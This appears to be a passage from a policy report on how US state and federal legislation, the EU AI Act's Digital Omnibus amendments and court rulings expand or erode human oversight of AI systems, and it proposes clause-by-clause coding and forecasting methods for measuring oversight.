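The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

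A count of enacted AI laws would therefore include three from Colorado, one adopting the safeguards, one postponing them and one removing many of them. The 2024 duties had never taken effect, so Colorado gave up planned safeguards rather than existing oversight. Federal pressure may have contributed, but businesses and Polis had wanted changes since the Act passed.

### Four attempts at preemption

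Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress used a large budget bill to propose a moratorium on enforcing most state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI. They first proposed ten years, then five as a compromise. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the original proposal. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

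The moratorium would have made many state AI laws unenforceable and replaced them with "essentially nothing" (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). It would have appeared in a tally of federal legislation as part of one new law.

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

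Neither measure cancelled a state law. The order binds federal agencies and pressures states through lawsuits and funding, while the framework is only a recommendation. EPIC argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. A bill tracker would miss both measures, although either might make a state legislator hesitate.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and hire a licensed independent auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. In exchange, states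 could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers regarding independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This limit is narrower than the draft's, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, points out that it has no expiry date.

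| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most laws that restrict AI | Ten years, later five | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Enforce laws that specifically regulate model development | Three years | Audits, published safety plans, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | No expiry | The same, plus emergency orders |

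The emergency orders would give the government an AI-specific power to stop a running system, which American law now lacks. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the model posed such a risk. But these orders would become the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The government might then be unable to use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic's models in June.

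#### After the midterms

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would remove much of the objection to preemption, though somebody would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

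The president can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation but sees the veto threat as an opening for lighter rules. Smith does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

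At the start of December, no federal statute had displaced state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. If the sponsors then reintroduce it, a count of bills will include it twice.

### One national rule or fifty

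Companies reasonably complain that because a developer trains one model for the whole country, the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. A small firm may also have to pay lawyers to read dozens of statutes before selling a product. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines and that bipartisan rules are more likely to survive a change of government.

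Federal rules could also provide better oversight than the state laws they replace. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, compares the June draft with an Illinois law that will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors might compete by being lenient. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke bad auditors' licences.

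For frontier models, however, the patchwork of state laws is fairly simple. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The three states set different deadlines for reporting most kinds of serious incident, but a developer could meet them all by reporting within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and foreign proposals are converging on the same few measures. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called the approach "reverse federalism", since matching laws in several big states can serve as a national standard before Congress acts.

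State rules on chatbots vary more. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. But the June draft would have left states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI products, so it would have reduced this variation less than one might expect from its supporters' complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

The argument against preemption is that Congress may remove state protections without supplying equal ones. Bullock thinks the June draft is the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but calls it "net-negative" as written because it preempts too much. The greatest harm, in this view, would come from preventing states from passing laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks easier to see. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, so a federal standard that suited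 2026 could remain in place long after it became inadequate.

The draft would also leave a gap at the start, because its three-year limit on states would run from enactment, while developers would have up to a year to arrange their first audit. A supporter of the later FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked for a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Adding that guarantee seems an easy improvement.

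#### Who supported the draft

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Safety groups liked the audits but not the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

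The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, answered with a "hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called preemption a "non-starter".

The draft would have let state attorneys general keep part of their role. They could have requested confidential reports and sued developers that broke the federal rules, but the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own. Their independence would therefore have depended on how often it did so.

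Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but supports the FRONTIER Act because its preemption is narrower, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This change of position is better evidence than a general statement of support because it followed a specific change in the text. But an interest group's approval or anger cannot establish whether a bill reduces oversight, so coders need to read the clauses.

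### Coding a bill clause by clause

A coding scheme should record each clause that affects oversight as a separate entry, because one bill can both expand and reduce oversight. Six fields per entry are enough for most purposes.

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Direction | Whether the clause increases or reduces people's ability to see, question, correct or stop AI systems |
| Scope | The companies, agencies, systems or laws it covers |
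| Legal force | A binding duty, a power that officials may use, a ban, voluntary guidance or permission to spend money |
| Enforcement | Who can enforce it, and with what penalty |
| Stage | Draft, introduced, passed by one chamber, enacted, in force, vetoed, postponed, repealed or lapsed |
| Expiry | The date on which the clause stops applying, if there is one |

A coder can decide the direction by reusing the questions about seeing and correcting that separate erosion from ordinary deregulation. A clause that limits state power gets its own entry, even if the same bill contains a generous federal replacement.

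Three clauses of the June 2026 draft would be coded like this:

| Field | Independent audits | Limit on state laws | Money for the federal testing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Increase | Reduction | Increase |
| Scope | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | State laws that specifically regulate model development | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Legal force | Binding duty | Ban on making or enforcing such laws | Permission to spend $100 million a year |
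| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Companies could challenge a state law in court | None, since Congress must still provide the money |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Discussion draft | Discussion draft |
| Expiry | None | Three years after enactment | None coded |

The enforcement field shows a weakness in the audits. Bullock notes that the center could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. It is less clear what would happen if an auditor reported that the developer's safety measures were inadequate, so the audits are more certain to inform officials than to help them correct problems.

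The entry for money needs similar caution, because authorising spending does not provide the money. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compares the $100 million with a current budget of $15 million, the highest published figure for the center. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal staff to enforce them, the draft's rules would be "just words on paper".

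#### Coding what a preemption clause covers

The scope of the limit on state laws is the hardest entry to record, because careful readers disagree about it. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would preempt a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would survive, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to be among the laws most affected.

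Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

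On this broader reading, the draft would also have displaced Colorado's replacement law, some California privacy rules and parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. But Trahan's office lists general laws on such material among those the draft would preserve. A coder should record both the narrow and the broad reading, list the laws that would be displaced under each, and update the entry when a court rules.

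#### What a net score would hide

Adding up a bill's clause scores would make bills easy to compare but lose most of the useful information. Suppose coders score each clause from −3 to +3, and give a bill +2 for its audits and −3 for its limit on state laws. Its net score is −1, the same as a bill whose only effect is to let companies file one report a little later.

The score would also change over time, because the clauses start and stop on different dates. If developers use the full year before their first audit, and Congress lets the limit on states expire, the result is:

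| Time after enactment | Audits | Limit on state laws | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Second and third years | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Fourth year onward | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The average is about −1.7 over the first three years and +0.9 over the first ten, so supporters and opponents could both use this scoring honestly and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different periods. If Congress renewed the limit on states, the net score would stay at −1 from the second year on.

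The two clauses also affect different kinds of oversight. Audits help federal officials see what a few large developers do about catastrophic risks. A state's power to legislate lets people respond to harms that the auditors were never asked to consider. More audits do not restore that power, so an indicator should show gains and losses separately so that readers can decide whether the exchange is worthwhile.

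### Bills that may never pass

A pending bill changes nothing about oversight until it becomes law. It should therefore stay out of any measure of present oversight, although it can be useful in a forecast. Let *p* be the chance that a clause becomes law and *s* the size of its effect. The expected effect is

*E* = *p* × *s*.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. One of the most ambitious, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI. Its effect would be enormous, but the president, who wants light regulation, would almost certainly veto it, and Congress looks very unlikely to reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If the bill had an effect of 10 and a 1 percent chance of passing, its expected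 effect would be 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a modest bill with an effect of 1 and a 20 percent chance.

Those probabilities are invented, but past results can help in estimating real ones. About 12 percent of state AI bills became law in 2025, and CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals on frontier models failed while more modest ones passed. A Republican sponsor may also improve a bill's chances while a Republican president can veto it. That could favour a proposal such as Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

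Forecasters should estimate the chance of each clause separately, because Congress can pass a bill after removing its most important part. For example, the 2025 budget bill became law without the moratorium on state AI laws. Forecasters should also publish their estimates before the vote, so that others can check their accuracy.

### Vetoes, delays and lapses

A count of new laws also misses government decisions not to act. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to have independent audits and be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires neither. The veto removed no existing oversight, so it should not count as erosion. But if governors keep vetoing stronger rules while AI takes on more work, existing laws will cover a shrinking share of the risk.

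Researchers can code a delay by recording the law's original starting date and the new one. Colorado's postponement lasted only five months, but it gave the legislature time to replace the law before anyone had to comply. The EU has also postponed parts of its AI Act, and recording the same two dates there would allow a comparison with Colorado.

Lapses are the easiest outcome to miss because a law can expire without a vote. A 2015 federal law lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking antitrust liability. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political disputes were holding up a long-term renewal. The June draft would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035. If such a law expires, companies may share less information, but the number of bills introduced, passed or repealed stays the same. Coders should therefore keep a calendar of expiry dates and check what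 happened on each one. For spending, they should compare the amount Congress authorised with the amount it provided each year.

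## The EU AI Act's delays and amendments as a test case

The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules for more than three times as long as Colorado did. The EU is a useful test case because a single amending law delayed some duties, weakened others and gave regulators new powers.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, including those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027. The high-risk rules matter most for human oversight because they require providers (the companies that supply the systems) to design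 systems that people can monitor, override and stop.

The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The result, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

### What the law changed

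The table lists the changes that affect oversight and leaves out technical corrections.

| Subject | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Delay of 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Delay of 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Delay of 4 months |
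| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Delay of 12 months |
| AI literacy of staff | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support its development | Weaker |
| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | Entry includes a summary of the reasons and a list of countries | Entry omits both | Weaker |
| Smaller firms | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms | The same for somewhat larger firms, and simpler quality management for more small firms | Weaker |
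| AI as a "safety component" of a product | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people | Weaker |
| Plans for monitoring systems after sale | Binding template | Guidance with a voluntary template | Weaker |
| Testing unfinished high-risk systems in real conditions | Stand-alone systems only | Regulated products too | Weaker |
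| Machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | The Commission must add matching rules to machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Depends on later rules |
| Products under overlapping laws | Both sets of duties apply | The Commission may limit duplicate duties if protection stays equal | Depends on later rules |
| Requests for documents by equality bodies and other rights authorities | A general power to request them | Requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents | Mixed |
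| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it | Other providers and users may too, if strictly necessary | Stronger, at some cost to privacy |
| Firms whose AI another company turns into a high-risk system | Duty to cooperate | More detailed duty, backed by fines | Stronger |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, adding AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent | Stronger |
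| The AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems built on a model from the same provider | Also systems from the same corporate group, and AI in very large platforms and search engines | Stronger |

An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts 11 changes, while the law itself makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act.

Coders should work from the text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, because even good summaries contain errors. The law gives existing systems four months to start marking AI-generated content, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, dates the law's adoption to 29 May, but Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

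### Why the Commission wanted more time

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and a harmonised standard turns them into specific procedures and tests. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what adequate accuracy means, for example, and a regulator may later disagree.

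In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament and Council also cite missing guidance and late national authorities in the law's recitals, which explain its purpose, and argue that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. Parliament's statement on the May deal, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, adds the aim of preventing legal uncertainty. Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

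These reasons are good but incomplete. Companies do not have to use harmonised standards, so the duties could have started without them, though at a higher cost. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. The recitals list these among the missing items, so the Commission was responsible for part of the delay it cited as a reason for postponement.

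Civil society groups and some members of Parliament objected that people already affected by hiring, credit and policing systems would have to wait another 16 months for protection. The delay also favours organisations that fell behind over companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026.

Negotiators rejected two of the Commission's proposals, according to Freshfields. One would have ended the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and the other would have loosened the test for using sensitive data to detect bias.

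After the law took effect, critics turned to its enforcement. In October, Uuk reported complaints about the pace and resources of enforcement, and said the Commission's critics included an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. In November, according to Uuk, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

Other critics think the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the EU only gave itself more time. This is largely right about the high-risk rules, since most of the duties are unchanged and only start later.

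### Systems the rules may never reach

The postponement allows more high-risk systems to remain exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules even after those rules take effect. The Act exempts systems that reach the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act already contained this exemption, but the cut-off date has moved with the rules, so stand-alone systems released during the additional 16 months can also qualify.

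According to the European Parliament and Council's recitals, the exemption covers every copy of a design. A company that sells a hiring tool to one private employer on 1 December 2027 can still sell the unchanged tool to others in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the hypothetical benefits agency were in the EU and bought a system that reached the market just before the new cut-off date, that system would be exempt for 32 months.

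Let *n* be the number of new high-risk designs per month, *d* the length of the delay in months, and *r* the share of exempt designs that change significantly each year. The number of additional designs still exempt *t* years after the rules start is

*E* = *n* × *d* × (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

If 50 new designs enter the market each month, a 16-month delay exempts 800 more. If a quarter of them change significantly each year, about 340 are still exempt after three years. If providers avoid redesigning their systems to keep the exemption, and only 5 percent change each year, about 690 are still exempt.

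AI products change often, which may limit the problem, but much depends on whether regulators and courts consider changes such as a new underlying model to be significant. The number of exempt systems will be hard to find out, because they are also exempt from the duty to register high-risk systems. Authorities could ask providers that rely on the exemption to declare it publicly.

### Late national authorities

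National governments were late too. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale and can fine companies, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess some systems in advance. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Many had not announced their choice or had not written it into law.

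Some member states were still not ready a year later. Germany's implementing law, which puts the Federal Network Agency in charge, cleared the upper house of parliament in July 2026. TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, welcomed the law but called for a rapid build-up of capable supervisors (*KI-MIG*). In August, the newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that Danes had no established way to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026).

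An article by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, concludes that governments complied with the Act's duty to notify their authorities. Its total averages about 74 authorities per country. Marcelin found contact points for only eight countries on the Commission's list in March 2026. Both findings can be true because a government can list dozens of existing regulators before it gives any of them staff for AI or decides which one will be the contact point.

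A better indicator would use the Act's eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use, such as education and employment. For each area in each of the 27 countries, an analyst would check whether some body has the legal power to act and at least one person assigned to the work. Coverage would be the share of yes answers out of 216, so 162 would mean 75 percent. A government could not raise this figure just by adding names to a list. The country-by-country overview kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, could be a starting point.

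The amended law makes it more urgent for countries to name their market surveillance authorities. An equality body that wants a company's documents under the Act must now request them through that authority. If a country has not named one, the equality body cannot request documents under the Act, although it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

### A verdict on each part

The questions that separate deregulation from erosion have different answers for different parts of the law. All parts went through the same process, which was open but fast. Parliament and the Council both voted, and the EU's data protection bodies gave an opinion in January 2026. But the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, gave its opinion on 7 May, the day of the deal, probably too late to influence it.

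Postponing the high-risk rules delayed a planned gain in oversight but removed no existing ability to see or correct AI systems, because the rules had never applied. No special safeguard applies in the meantime, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still do. The delay is temporary for now, since it ends automatically on fixed dates.

The exemption for older systems is closer to a retreat. For systems that private organisations use, it has no end date and no replacement. It will become harder to withdraw as more companies rely on it. Even so, it removes planned oversight rather than existing oversight.

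The law changed the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, so the guide that counts 11 changes is not quite right to state that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The change may be small. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording, and the old duty only required organisations to ensure sufficient literacy "to their best extent". Lawmakers also doubted that a strict duty suited every organisation. But oversight depends on people who understand the systems they use, so this change comes closer than any other in the law to eroding existing oversight. Testing a sample of staff every year would show whether their competence has fallen.

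The public register will no longer give a provider's reasons for deciding that a system is not high-risk. This is a small loss of public information. Regulators are little affected because authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers will no longer see the part of the entry most likely to reveal a weak justification.

Making more of the smaller firms eligible for lower maximum fines is ordinary deregulation, because they still have to meet the Act's requirements. Lower fines may weaken their incentive to do so. For most breaches, the maximum for a newly eligible firm with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million. The maximum for banned practices does not change.

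The narrower definition of a product's safety component is also mostly deregulation, since it still covers AI whose failure would endanger people. One risk is that providers, who determine a system's intended purpose, may understate it. The change for machinery can't be judged yet because it depends on whether the Commission writes matching rules by August 2028. If it does, the duties only move from one law to another. If it doesn't, AI in machinery will lack the planned protections.

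The AI Office's wider role is a clear gain for oversight, at least on paper. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, demand explanations and order a system off the market. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion. National authorities can ask the office to investigate, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. Whether it can use these powers depends on its staffing. The two new bans address serious harms but do little to help people oversee AI in general.

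### What would show a pause or a retreat by 2028

| What to check | Sign of a pause | Sign of a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates | The high-risk rules apply in December 2027 and August 2028 | A new law postpones them again |
| Standards | The remaining standards arrive in time for companies to use them | Most are still missing in mid-2027 |
| Machinery | Matching rules apply by August 2028 | The Commission misses the date |
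| Enforcement | An authority takes up a first high-risk case in 2028 | No country has staff who could take one up |

A second postponement would be visible well in advance. The first took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to the law's entry into force. At the same speed, a proposal to move the December 2027 date would have to appear by late March 2027. Legislators might also add a delay to a bill already under negotiation, such as the related package on data and cybersecurity, on which Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

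Late standards will give the earliest warning of another delay. On 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The others were still in development that month. The Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have given companies six months to prepare once standards and other support were ready, or twelve months for AI in products. By that measure, the standards for stand-alone systems need to be ready by early June 2027 and those for products by early August 2027. If the standards arrive in November 2027, the Commission could call them delivered, but companies would have a fair argument for another delay.

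Standards that arrive on time can still be weak. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether a test is strict enough if they cannot see who proposed it and who objected to it. An analyst should therefore record how open the drafting was as well as when each standard appeared.

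A first enforcement case would be the best evidence that the delay was a pause rather than a retreat, because it requires rules in force, an authority with legal powers and staff who know what to look for. An order to correct a faulty hiring tool would show this as well as a fine would. The lack of a finished case by the end of 2028 would prove little, because the stand-alone rules will have applied for only 13 months. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers within weeks of gaining its powers, so a year should be enough for a national authority to start asking questions. If no authority in the 27 member states has questioned a provider of a high-risk system by then, a retreat would be the more likely explanation.

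## Court rulings on who answers for AI

People harmed by an AI system can often sue rather than wait for a regulator to question its provider. Courts then decide who must answer for the harm and what that party must disclose. They also decide how far regulators' powers extend and whether a state or the national government may make the rules. Rulings are public and dated, so they are attractive as an indicator, but some matter far more than others, and most disputes never produce one.

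### Who can be sued

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In October 2024 she sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Their main defences, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), were that the app was not a product, so product liability law did not apply, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Google also argued that it was only an investor and service provider.

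In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case, along with one claim, but let the rest go ahead, including the claims against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

If higher courts disagreed with Conway about whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims against chatbot companies would probably fail. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that it does, so a plaintiff would have to meet the strict test for incitement to violence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal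 such a ruling immediately.

No appeal court considered the question in this case. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and Garcia permanently dismissed the suit on 15 October. Three days earlier, Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy after several lawsuits and trouble earning revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The case leaves only one trial judge's opinion, which other judges may follow or ignore. As of 25 October, according to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

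Other cases may settle the speech question. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

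#### Suing the supplier instead of the employer

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American employment discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a software supplier could be such an agent. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Lin reasoned that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

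Lin's main rulings in 2026 also went mostly against Workday. In March she held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive). In June she held that under California law Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

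None of these rulings found that Workday had discriminated against anyone. In November the company asked Lin not to let applicants sue as a group, and to break up the existing group of more than 15,000 people in the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that employers made the decisions. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued. If Workday wins, many applicants may find it too expensive to continue alone.

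### What a company must explain

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar division of responsibility in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the applicant's data and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been treated as making a decision.

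The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. Providing a mathematical formula is not sufficient, though explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

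If the invented benefits agency were in the EU and its caseworkers drew strongly on the system's recommendations, the trade-secret clause would therefore not justify refusing all explanation. Both judgments are final and bind courts in all 27 member states. EU lawmakers can still change the GDPR, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for the article on automated decisions.

The American applicants have had less success obtaining evidence. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not oblige the company to disclose them. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood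 advise other companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers to help protect the results from disclosure. If companies take this advice, they may do more testing but reveal less of what they find.

Beeler also ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. This resembles the gap that the Court of Justice closed in *SCHUFA*. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own workforce records because the company uses the same tools to hire its staff.

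### How much power regulators keep

When Congress has not written a law about a new technology, American agencies often apply an old one. From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, so agencies lose less power under new AI laws than under old laws they want to apply to AI.

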